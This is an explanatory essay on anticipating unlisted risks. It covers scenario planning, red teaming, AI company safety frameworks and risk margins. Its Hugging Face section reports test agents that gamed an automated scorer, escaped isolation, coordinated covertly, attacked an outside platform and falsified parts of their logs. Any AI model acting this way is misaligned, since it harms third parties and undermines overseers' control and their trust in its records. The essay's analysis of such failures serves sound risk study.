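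In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top managers two groups of scenarios. In one, a disruption hit the oil supply in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate their terms. In the other, enough oil kept flowing, and the planners spelled out what that would take, which let managers who had counted on business as usual see how much they had been assuming. One version needed "three miracles": large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no war or accident at a time when nobody had spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary oil. With five regions and independent outcomes, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

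Shell then asked its main operating companies to check their strategies against two of the disrupted futures and one in which the world muddled through. In 1973, before the Arab oil embargo began that October, the planners added "phantom" futures in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. They used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

Shell's planners combined facts about reserves, budgets and demand that other people had looked at separately, and they took the result seriously. They had not discovered a previously unknown cause. Much of their work was forecasting. Wack writes of the disruption that by 1973 "we knew it would happen". This fits poorly with the claim in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about prediction.

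Even at Shell, the stories changed fewer decisions than is commonly believed. Wack estimates that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. The business magazine strategy+business reports that most companies struggle to turn imagined futures into decisions. Wack was also describing his own work, and the case is famous because the embargo happened, while companies that prepared carefully for something that never happened seldom write it up.

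### What experiments have found

Few researchers have tested scenario planning with a comparison group. Paul Schoemaker had business students estimate ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they built scenarios, and their ranges became wider. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, that is probably an improvement. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, management students who worked through a scenario exercise were less swayed by whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss. Neither result shows that people became better at anticipating surprises.

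Philip Tetlock's results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) are less encouraging. After working through detailed stories about the future of countries such as Canada, experts raised their probabilities for many incompatible outcomes at once, and the totals rose well above 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the experts most open to different views, who had until then been the better forecasters. Like the Tel Aviv physicians, they gave extra weight to whatever they had just considered.

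Imagining an event can also change what people do. In a 1982 experiment in Arizona, researchers gave some homeowners information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20 percent of the informed group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of those who had imagined it. A vivid story about a flood might likewise lead a hospital to buy a better pump, even if it doesn't need one.

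### Why detail misleads

The main objection to detailed stories comes from a basic rule of probability, the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

so a detail can lower a story's probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose a story about the hospital has ten steps, from a wet winter to a ruined basement, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the steps before it. A reader would find every step reasonable. The whole story nevertheless has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

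People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that they had asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake flood cannot be more likely, because California is in North America, but the average answer was 3.1 percent for the earthquake flood and 2.2 percent for any such flood. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. They gave a probability of 0.14 percent to a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47 percent to such a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

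The earthquake and the invasion each supply a cause, which makes the outcome easier to picture. Stories like these can mislead people who use them to judge risk, because the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true.

Defenders of scenario planning reply that the stories are meant to test plans. A car maker learns from driving a car into a concrete block at a set speed, although hardly any driver will ever have exactly that crash. In the same way, a story in which a storm brings down a power line on a particular night in March could reveal that a hospital's pumps and alarm would lose power together. That exact story is very unlikely to happen, but many other events would expose the same weakness.

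This is a good reply as long as planners use stories only to find weaknesses. But a hospital with a limited budget also has to decide which weaknesses to fix, so it needs to know how often each would matter. For that it has to estimate the probability of any event that cuts the power, which is far higher than the probability of the story. Planners who have spent weeks on the story may find it hard to think about causes other than the storm.

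### Running a plan through thousands of futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out robust decision making, a method that replaces the handful of stories with a computer search. Analysts start with a plan and a simulation of the system it is meant for. They give each uncertain input a range instead of a single best guess, run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations, and mark the runs in which it fails. They then use an algorithm to search for a simple description of the conditions that the failures share, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run everything again. They don't need probabilities until the end, when somebody has to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth the cost of preventing.

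Suppose both of the hospital's pumps have stopped and the basement can hold 40 cubic metres of water before anything important gets wet. Groundwater comes in at 2 to 12 cubic metres an hour, and the technician takes one to eight hours to arrive. If the analysts spread their runs evenly over these ranges, the basement floods in about 30 percent of them. That share depends on the ranges they chose, so it isn't the probability of a flood. The runs are more useful for showing that the basement never floods if the technician arrives within three hours and twenty minutes, however fast the water comes in within that range. A contract that guarantees arrival within three hours would therefore prevent a flood in every run, and the hospital doesn't have to predict how wet the climate will become.

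RAND applied the method to a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the region became drier, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground. A planner might have thought of each condition without realising that this combination was the dangerous one. The method is therefore well suited to finding scenarios that were missed because nobody combined the listed faults.

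But it searches only the variables in the model. The hospital's simulation has no variable for the shared electrical panel, so more runs would not find that problem. A panel fault would silence the alarm, nobody would call the technician, and the delay could be far longer than eight hours. If the modeller had allowed delays of up to 24 hours, without asking what might cause them, the simulation would have shown that even the slowest inflow could flood the basement. The hospital might then have arranged for a guard to check the basement twice a night, and so protected itself against a fault that nobody had identified. A wide range on the right variable can cover unknown causes, but somebody has to think of including the variable.

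### Storytellers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining stories with probabilities to assess the risks of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Analysts of a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many of the harms from frontier AI have not yet been identified, so analysts cannot assign probabilities to them.

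The framework behind dark speculation divides all possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those nobody has imagined. An event can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back. If people simply wait, they will eventually learn of the unimagined events when they happen. The purpose of dark speculation is to imagine these events before then by writing stories.

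They also want to counter the tendency to believe that the past contains every possible harm, including the worst. Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. The flood-plain managers who judged by the worst recent flood showed this tendency.

In this procedure, an agency, such as an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe. The story names the actors and describes their actions in order, and it should include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency adds their figures to its running estimate of the total risk, publishes the story and the figures, and repeats the process with a new story.

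Their model for the losses is standard in insurance. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the i-th one costs Zᵢ. If N(t) of them happen in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

and the expected loss per year is λξ, where ξ is the average cost of one event. The full model also includes slow, continuous changes in risk, but the loop does nothing to improve estimates of those. Adding up the expected losses for all observed and imagined events gives what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate. The unimagined events are part of the total risk but not of this estimate.

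Suppose a story describes an event that would happen once in 100 years and cost $2 billion. It adds $20 million a year to the estimate. Analysts who don't write stories might still take account of the event, and the model gives them a probability π of doing so. Their average error, compared with the storytellers' estimate, is

(π − 1)λξ

If π is one in four, they underestimate the risk by $15 million a year. They also underestimate how widely losses can vary. The standard deviation of the yearly loss from this one event is $200 million, ten times the average yearly loss, because the event causes a $2 billion loss in rare years and nothing in the rest.

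The precedent for this is American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury runs a programme that shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, and each year it asks them to work through imaginary attacks. In Carpenter and colleagues' example, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning on 19 September 2023 and spreads radioactive caesium. The Treasury specifies the explosive, the quantity of caesium and the wind, and insurers estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

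This shows that insurers can estimate the loss from a disaster that has never happened, which they can work out from the buildings and employees they cover downwind. The Treasury does not ask them how likely the bomb is, so the precedent supports only the easier half of the underwriters' job.

### Can speculation reach the unimagined?

The examples are dangers that people had already imagined, although the model assumes that every round of storytelling takes one event out of the unimagined group. Security officials had worried about radioactive bombs long before 2023, and the story made that known danger concrete enough to assess. Carpenter and colleagues' other main example, a terrorist who gets help from an AI system in making a chemical weapon, was also familiar. They take their broader categories, such as attacks on power grids and new pathogens, from existing lists of AI risks. Making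 a listed danger concrete is valuable because people may have dismissed it as vague, but this helps with underappreciated risks rather than unimagined ones.

No one can check whether the set of catastrophes that nobody has imagined is shrinking. Carpenter and colleagues accept that new technology may keep adding to it, and that even a varied group of storytellers may be unable to imagine some events. Their rule is to continue while another round of stories is worth more than it costs, but its worth depends on what the next story will contain. Comparing the stories of independent teams, like comparing two searches of the same project, would reveal nothing about events that no team could have thought of.

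The model also requires the underwriters' errors to average to zero. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check", but they treat the resulting errors as random noise, which makes the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. If all the underwriters have read the same vivid story, they may well err in the same direction, and more rounds would not correct that.

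They argue that biased speculation is still better than none, as long as it keeps producing new scenarios, but that isn't always true. Suppose the event in the $20 million story is so rare that it should add only $1 million a year. Analysts who ignore it are wrong by $1 million, while those who accept the underwriters' figure are wrong by $19 million. In general, ignoring an event gives a more accurate total than including it at more than twice its true value.

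Their safeguard is to keep storytellers and underwriters apart, so that underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low probability. This is sensible, and better than letting storytellers judge how likely their own stories are. But the mathematical argument for it assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating frequency get smaller as catastrophes get larger. The reverse seems more likely, because insurers have data from thousands of small claims but none on the end of civilisation.

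A large collection of stories would allow a partial test of the probabilities assigned to them. Suppose underwriters give each of 100 independent events a probability of one in 1,000 a year. If they are right, about one event should occur per decade, and the chance of a decade with none is 37 percent. If they have set the probabilities ten times too low, about ten events should occur per decade, and a decade with none is almost impossible. If they have set them ten times too high, the chance of a decade with none is 90 percent. Ten years without an event would therefore almost rule out probabilities that were ten times too low, but would be only weak evidence that they were ten times too high.

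Carpenter and colleagues also raise two dangers in the process. Analysts may become overconfident because they have speculated, and underestimate whatever they haven't imagined. And an AI system that wants to cause harm might read the published stories and choose an approach that isn't in them. They suggest keeping some stories private, although other researchers then couldn't check or build on them.

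### How "AI 2027" has fared

The best-known detailed story about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and soon surpass people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives, partly by luck.

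*AI 2027* states that "our goal is predictive accuracy", so the defence that such stories only test plans does not fully apply to it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his colleagues chose what they thought most likely on the most important points, then filled in details they knew to be improbable. He recalls putting the probability that AI systems would end up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

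Lifland also explains how choosing the likeliest course month by month can make a scenario unrealistic. An extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month would always be left out, although it has a 52 percent chance of happening within two years. With ten independent events of this kind, the chance that none happens in two years is less than one in a thousand, so the most probable story, one without surprises, is almost certainly wrong. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more "crazy" events, though critics would have attacked each one.

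Writing the story tested a plan. The team tried for some time to write a good ending for a world in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but couldn't produce one that seemed realistic. From this they learned how much the hopeful ending depended on the problem being easy.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the story, estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the story. It finds most of the qualitative predictions on track.

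| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent is an average over categories, which the graders used because 7 of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent.

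Part of the shortfall arose because the team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, so later gains started from a lower base. This fits Wack's claim that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the accompanying forecast, had thought AI that outperforms the best human programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the team did. Writers can report such a disagreement in a forecast, but they have to pick one date for a story.

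Outsiders have graded the story similarly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by MIT Technology Review, which found the story largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, and AI's ability to write code and break into computers. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the story, put progress at about 70 percent of the projected pace until recently. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thinks AI's core abilities are now ahead of schedule. These are good results for such a specific story, especially since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the same period.

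The story's predictions about society were less accurate. According to the same check, the stock market had not risen by 30 percent and 10,000 people had not marched against AI in Washington, while campaigns against data centres, a more local grievance, did well in the midterm elections. The story also predicted that one company would pull clearly ahead. That lead matters to the plot because OpenBrain can slow down only if its rivals are months behind.

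A story's grade reflects only what its authors wrote down. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The graders discuss this incident, and it affects the grade, only because the story happened to claim that such extreme incidents had stopped. The story's final catastrophe is still untested, and its main elements (a race between companies, AI with the wrong goals and an engineered disease) were on lists of AI risks well before 2025.

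## Red teaming and the search for unlisted risks

Red teaming assigns adversaries to try to make a plan or system fail. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which a red side played the Soviet Union. A story or simulation contains only what its maker thinks to include, but an adversary may find a weakness that the planners missed. If the adversary works on the real system, they may even find one that neither side had imagined.

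### Attacking a plan, an exercise or a working system

Red teams can attack a plan on paper. An outside engineer might study a hospital's drawings and find five ways to flood the basement. This resembles a pre-mortem, except that the critic did not write the plan and has no reason to protect it.

Red teams can also play the opponent in an exercise. At a hospital, one group might play a storm, deciding when the power fails and which roads flood, while the staff respond around a table. Because each side can react to the other, the exercise may expose a response that makes matters worse. But an umpire or computer program determines the result of each move, based on what somebody already believes about pumps and roads.

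A red team can also test the working system. On a dry day, it might switch off the main pump, lift the float switch by hand and pull circuit breakers to see what happens.

AI companies have added to the confusion over the term "red teaming". Koessler and Schuett (2023) point out in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that these companies use it both for testing an organisation's security with an attacker's mindset and for trying to get harmful outputs from an AI model. They think "boundary or stress testing" is a better name for the second activity. The distinction matters because a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model even if nobody has tried to break into or out of the computers that run it.

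### Why a working system can surprise its testers

If the red team switches off the breaker on the hospital's shared electrical panel, both pumps and the alarm lose power, even if nobody on the team had thought about the wiring. A test can therefore reveal a fault that a discussion might miss, because people in a discussion can only answer from what they believe about the building.

Software testers can find faults in a program without guessing beforehand what they are. In 1988 the computer scientist Barton Miller was working over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line added random characters that crashed ordinary programs. Miller and his students then fed random characters to the standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. In 1990 they reported that they had crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version. After a program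 crashed, they could look for the cause.

Testers still have to trigger the fault and notice the result. A one-day test of the hospital's pumps would not reveal that the groundwater is slowly dissolving their seals. But a tester who opened a pump after five years of use would see the damage without knowing any chemistry.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

An exercise falls between a discussion and a real test, and its rules can remove the surprises it produces. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined live troops with computer simulation. It involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. The blue side used the newest American methods against a hostile country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side.

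Blue expected to intercept red's communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. When blue's fleet entered the Gulf, red struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier, losses that would have killed thousands of sailors in a real war.

The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They told red to put its air defences where blue could destroy them, and did not let it shoot at the aircraft carrying blue's troops. Van Riper stopped commanding the red side after learning that the controllers were overruling his orders. Blue won, and the command later acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had restricted red so much that the ending was scripted.

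The command had a good reason to restart the exercise, because the troops were available for only about three weeks and it wanted to try out landings and other operations that it could not practise with a sunken fleet. The later restrictions are much harder to defend, because they prevented red from finding anything else while the command could still present blue's victory as evidence that its methods worked.

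Van Riper's attack was a familiar kind of risk. Less than two years earlier, suicide bombers in a small boat had blown a hole in the destroyer USS *Cole* and killed 17 sailors. The exercise suggested that American planners had underrated the threat of a larger attack of this kind. But that finding depends on how realistic the simulation was, and people still argue about whether such small boats could have carried the missiles and whether a real fleet would have sailed so close to the shore.

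### What a clean result is worth

In a targeted test, the organisers tell the testers which failures to look for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this structured red teaming and contrast it with open-ended red teaming, which "aims to discover previously unknown risks or risk pathways". Structured red teaming suits a danger already on the list, because testers can repeat the test and compare one version of a system with the next. Open-ended red teaming is harder to score, because nobody knows how many problems there were to find.

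Suppose the hospital's engineer sees a 10 percent chance that the building has a hidden fault like the shared panel. A red team then spends an afternoon on the system and finds nothing. If p is the engineer's original probability and d is the chance that this team would have found the fault if it existed, the new probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A team of pump mechanics might never think of cutting the power. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding the fault and found nothing, the engineer's estimate would fall only from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. If electricians with a 90 percent chance of finding it found nothing, the estimate would fall to 1.1 percent. The engineer would have had to wait through about 480 dry years to get nearly as much reassurance from floods alone.

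The value of d is itself a guess, and there is little to base it on for a fault that nobody has imagined. The hospital could plant ten faults and count how many the red team finds. That would expose a careless team, but somebody has to think of the planted faults, so a team could find all ten and still be poor at finding faults that nobody has imagined.

The setting and the time allowed affect d as much as the testers do. Years of weekly pump tests with the power on would never reveal the panel fault. What the testers count as a failure also matters. If they check only whether the backup pump starts, a pump that starts and runs backwards will pass.

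Making many attempts helps only if they resemble real use. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no failure, the 3/T rule, with T as the number of attempts instead of years, puts the failure rate under those conditions below about 0.3 percent. An AI system that people use a million times a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Even a million attempts without a failure would give no evidence about the effect of a real-world condition that was missing from the test.

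In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to calling an AI system safe because its developer could find no problem with it before release. They study safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In aerospace, they write, engineers justify confidence in an aircraft by the decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. This is a fair criticism of relying on tests alone, but designers can address only the hazards they know about, so an open-ended test may still find one that careful design missed.

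### What AI companies promise to look for

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable systems. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

One criterion is whether a company commits to looking for unknown risks before it releases a model. An internal search counts for 70 percent of the score and a search by outsiders for 30 percent. For full marks, the company must explain how much time, access and expertise the testers have and why that is enough. Readers need these details to judge how reassuring it is when testers find nothing.

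No company scored above 10 percent. The table also includes a separate criterion for noticing new risks after release.

| Company | Looking for unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
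| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 8% |

Even the scores above zero in the first column reflect very little. Amazon and G42 (an Emirati company) mention that red teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework.

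The criterion makes up 20 percent of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so it is worth 5 percent overall. A perfect score on it would raise Anthropic's total from 34 to 39 percent. A 5 percent weight seems low, given how much of the early risk from rockets and reactors came from causes that analysts had missed or underrated. But the weights reflect what the graders think matters in a policy document and don't estimate how much danger each part covers.

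A zero also doesn't show that a company never searches for unlisted risks, because Stelling and colleagues graded only the commitments in companies' frameworks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because the company might since have stopped. This approach is reasonable for finding out what outsiders can hold a company to, but it doesn't show how much the company searches in private.

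In an early version of its framework, OpenAI set up a workstream to find and add new categories of risk, and said the existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version they scored.

Some companies leave risks out for reasons that would also exclude many unfamiliar ones. Among other conditions, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible and measurable, but nobody can measure a danger before working out what it is. Cohere leaves out the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously, partly because researchers lack mature methods for studying how likely this is. Like the NRC, which tests whether experts find a scenario credible, Cohere treats a shortage of evidence as a reason to leave a scenario off the list.

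Finding a risk does little good if nobody adds it to the analysis. Stelling and colleagues graded each company's framework on whether it specifies how red-team findings will change the company's risk models. NVIDIA's scored 10 percent and the others scored zero.

The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause development unilaterally, and the company published a long explanation of the change. Stelling and colleagues mention the revision but did not score it, so Anthropic's row applies to the May 2025 version.

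### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the frameworks. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory developing the most capable models to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

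The code also requires signatories to list risks beyond these four to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and to work out which are "systemic", meaning serious enough to affect the EU market or society on a large scale. They must consider what is known about similar models, including incidents and near misses. Starting from broad kinds of harm is sensible, and resembles working backwards from a failure of the food supply.

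The code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. But this requirement is in the part about analysing risks that the company has already identified. A company could therefore explore a model's hacking abilities freely and never test for a kind of harm outside its list. If the testers came across such a harm anyway, the company would have to consider it.

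Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, so they have accepted some duty to search for unknown risks. Their frameworks scored zero for finding such risks, but the scores do not reflect this duty.

It's less clear how to search for unlisted risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the identification of unknown risks among the field's unsolved problems, along with events that have no precedent. Engineers developed methods such as the hazard and operability study for systems with clear boundaries and a defined purpose. A general-purpose model has neither, so it is hard to say what would count as a departure from its intended behavior.

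Databases of past AI incidents are only a partial substitute. Ziosi and colleagues note that many depend on voluntary reports and may contain the incidents that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Ready-made lists of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but Koessler and Schuett warn that they may also make a company's coverage look more complete than it is. A safety team using such a list could make the same mistake the students made with the fault tree.

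Ziosi and colleagues also observe that company frameworks focus more on a model's abilities than on what its surroundings allow it to do. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to other computers. An analyst who lists only the model's abilities will miss scenarios that arise from its tools and connections.

Feakins and colleagues ask who decides what counts as a hazard. Some safety cases for AI consider only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches that level. A high threshold keeps the analysis manageable, but it could lead a company to ignore small failures that would have warned it of a large one.

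Their own example also has a gap. To show that an AI system will not have a catastrophic impact, they examine two hazards, weapons capabilities and a model that deceives its developers about its goals. They offer this only as an illustration, but a real safety case would need some reason to think that no other hazard matters. This is the completeness problem that Lewis and colleagues found in reactor studies in 1978.

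### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a targeted test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards for the test. An automated scorer decided whether each AI agent had completed its task. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

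Some agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete. Many looked for a way to cheat, and the message board let them divide up the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

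The test therefore revealed something much more important than what it was meant to measure: hundreds of agents had organised themselves to attack another company. Individual scores would not have shown this, because they would have counted only the tasks each agent completed. They would even have made an agent that failed an impossible task look less capable than it was. OpenAI learned about the cooperation because the agents were acting on real computers, where they could do things the test's designers had not planned for.

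That is the advantage of testing a working system, but using one also allowed the test to do real harm. The designers of Castle Bravo also discovered their mistake through a test that harmed other people. Tests of a powerful system need limits that hold even if the testers are wrong about what it will do.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under study had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale. Red teams usually assume that their logs are accurate, but that assumption may be unsafe when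 the system under test can alter them.

### Was it foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested the technology without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

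Soon after the incident, OpenAI called it "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as unintended. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

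These positions conflict less than they seem to. An event can be unprecedented and unintended but still foreseeable. If every major laboratory faces the same problem, OpenAI may look less unusual, but it is also harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

At least part of the danger was anticipated. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. But an analyst might have known that models had this ability without expecting hundreds of isolated agents to cooperate.

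There had also been signs of cooperation among the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another in May, through software the company used internally. In early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face then escaped their test environment through another, previously unknown flaw in that software.

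The flaw was an unknown risk, but the agents' behaviour looks more like an underappreciated one. Companies already listed cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks of AI, and this incident combined them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw mainly a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones contrary to what their developers wanted, to solve hard tasks. A team that considered security and misalignment separately could easily have missed how one would lead to the other.

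Hindsight makes the events in May look like a clear warning. The 80 alleged losses of control also need caution, because the total does not show how serious they were or how many resembled the attack. If most were minor and unrelated, OpenAI would have struggled to pick out the few that mattered, as NASA did with its thousands of critical items. If many involved agents leaving their test environments, the company could have seen a pattern.

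What OpenAI's staff wrote between May and early July would be better evidence than either side's description of the incident. A warning from that period that communicating agents might attack an outside company would show that somebody had foreseen the danger. Without one, the dispute would be about how hard a company should have looked for the danger once its agents had started talking to one another.

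## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the cause

Moving the hospital's electrical panel upstairs protects it from any basement flood, whether the water comes from a failed pump, a burst main or a source nobody has thought of. Safeguards like this cost money, and where they are worth having depends partly on which plans have the largest unlisted risks. However, one well-known argument implies that comparing plans' unlisted risks is pointless.

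### Does incompleteness count equally against every option?

Kaplan and Garrick reply to their critic that every alternative to building reactors, including doing nothing, would need an analysis that is incomplete in the same way. They conclude that incompleteness is no reason to prefer one option over another, because it "applies to all branches" of the decision.

They are right that a critic who rejects reactors must also consider the alternatives. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation, and people can only choose between options that each have costs, benefits and risks. A country that decided against reactors in 1981 would probably have burned more coal, and an analysis of coal's risks could easily have covered mining accidents and smoke but left out climate change.

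But the argument holds only if the unlisted risk is about the same for every option, which Kaplan and Garrick do not state. If the risk differs, it can be a reason to choose one option over another, just as a buyer can prefer a car because it uses less fuel, even though all cars use some.

Suppose the hospital can keep a pump system with a long record and a calculated flood probability of one in 400 a year, or buy a new design with a calculated probability of one in 1,000. If engineers have already found nearly everything that goes wrong with the old system, its total risk is close to one in 400. If the new design is like the early space shuttle, its total risk is five times the calculated figure, or one in 200. The new system's total risk would then be about twice the old one's, even though its calculated risk is 60% lower.

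Two options can also be equally likely to have a hidden fault but differ in how easily the hospital could abandon them. Suppose it can either lease pumps by the year or dig a permanent drainage tunnel, and each has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that costs $100,000 a year. The hospital would end the lease after one bad year, so the expected loss from the pumps is $10,000. If it had to keep the tunnel for 30 years, the expected loss would be $300,000.

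Kaplan and Garrick's own method can handle both cases, since each option can have its own "other" row with its own probability and damage. Their reply therefore answers a critic who complains only that the list is incomplete, but not one who has evidence that the list is less complete for reactors than for the alternative, or that mistakes with reactors are harder to undo.

### Margins

Benjamin and colleagues used their ratios for rockets and other machines to write a guide for systems that have not yet operated. It gives a margin ratio m, the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the known risk. If analysts calculate a loss probability P, the total is about

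P × (1 + m)

| Kind of system | Margin ratio | Model for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | 0 | The shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| New, with familiar technology and little time pressure; safety ranks above cost | about 1 | Delta |
| New, with moderate time pressure; cost ranks at least level with safety | about 2 | Atlas |
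| New technology and significant time pressure; safety ranks above cost | about 2 | The shuttle, if safety had come first |
| New technology and significant time pressure; cost ranks at least level with safety | about 4 | The shuttle as it was |
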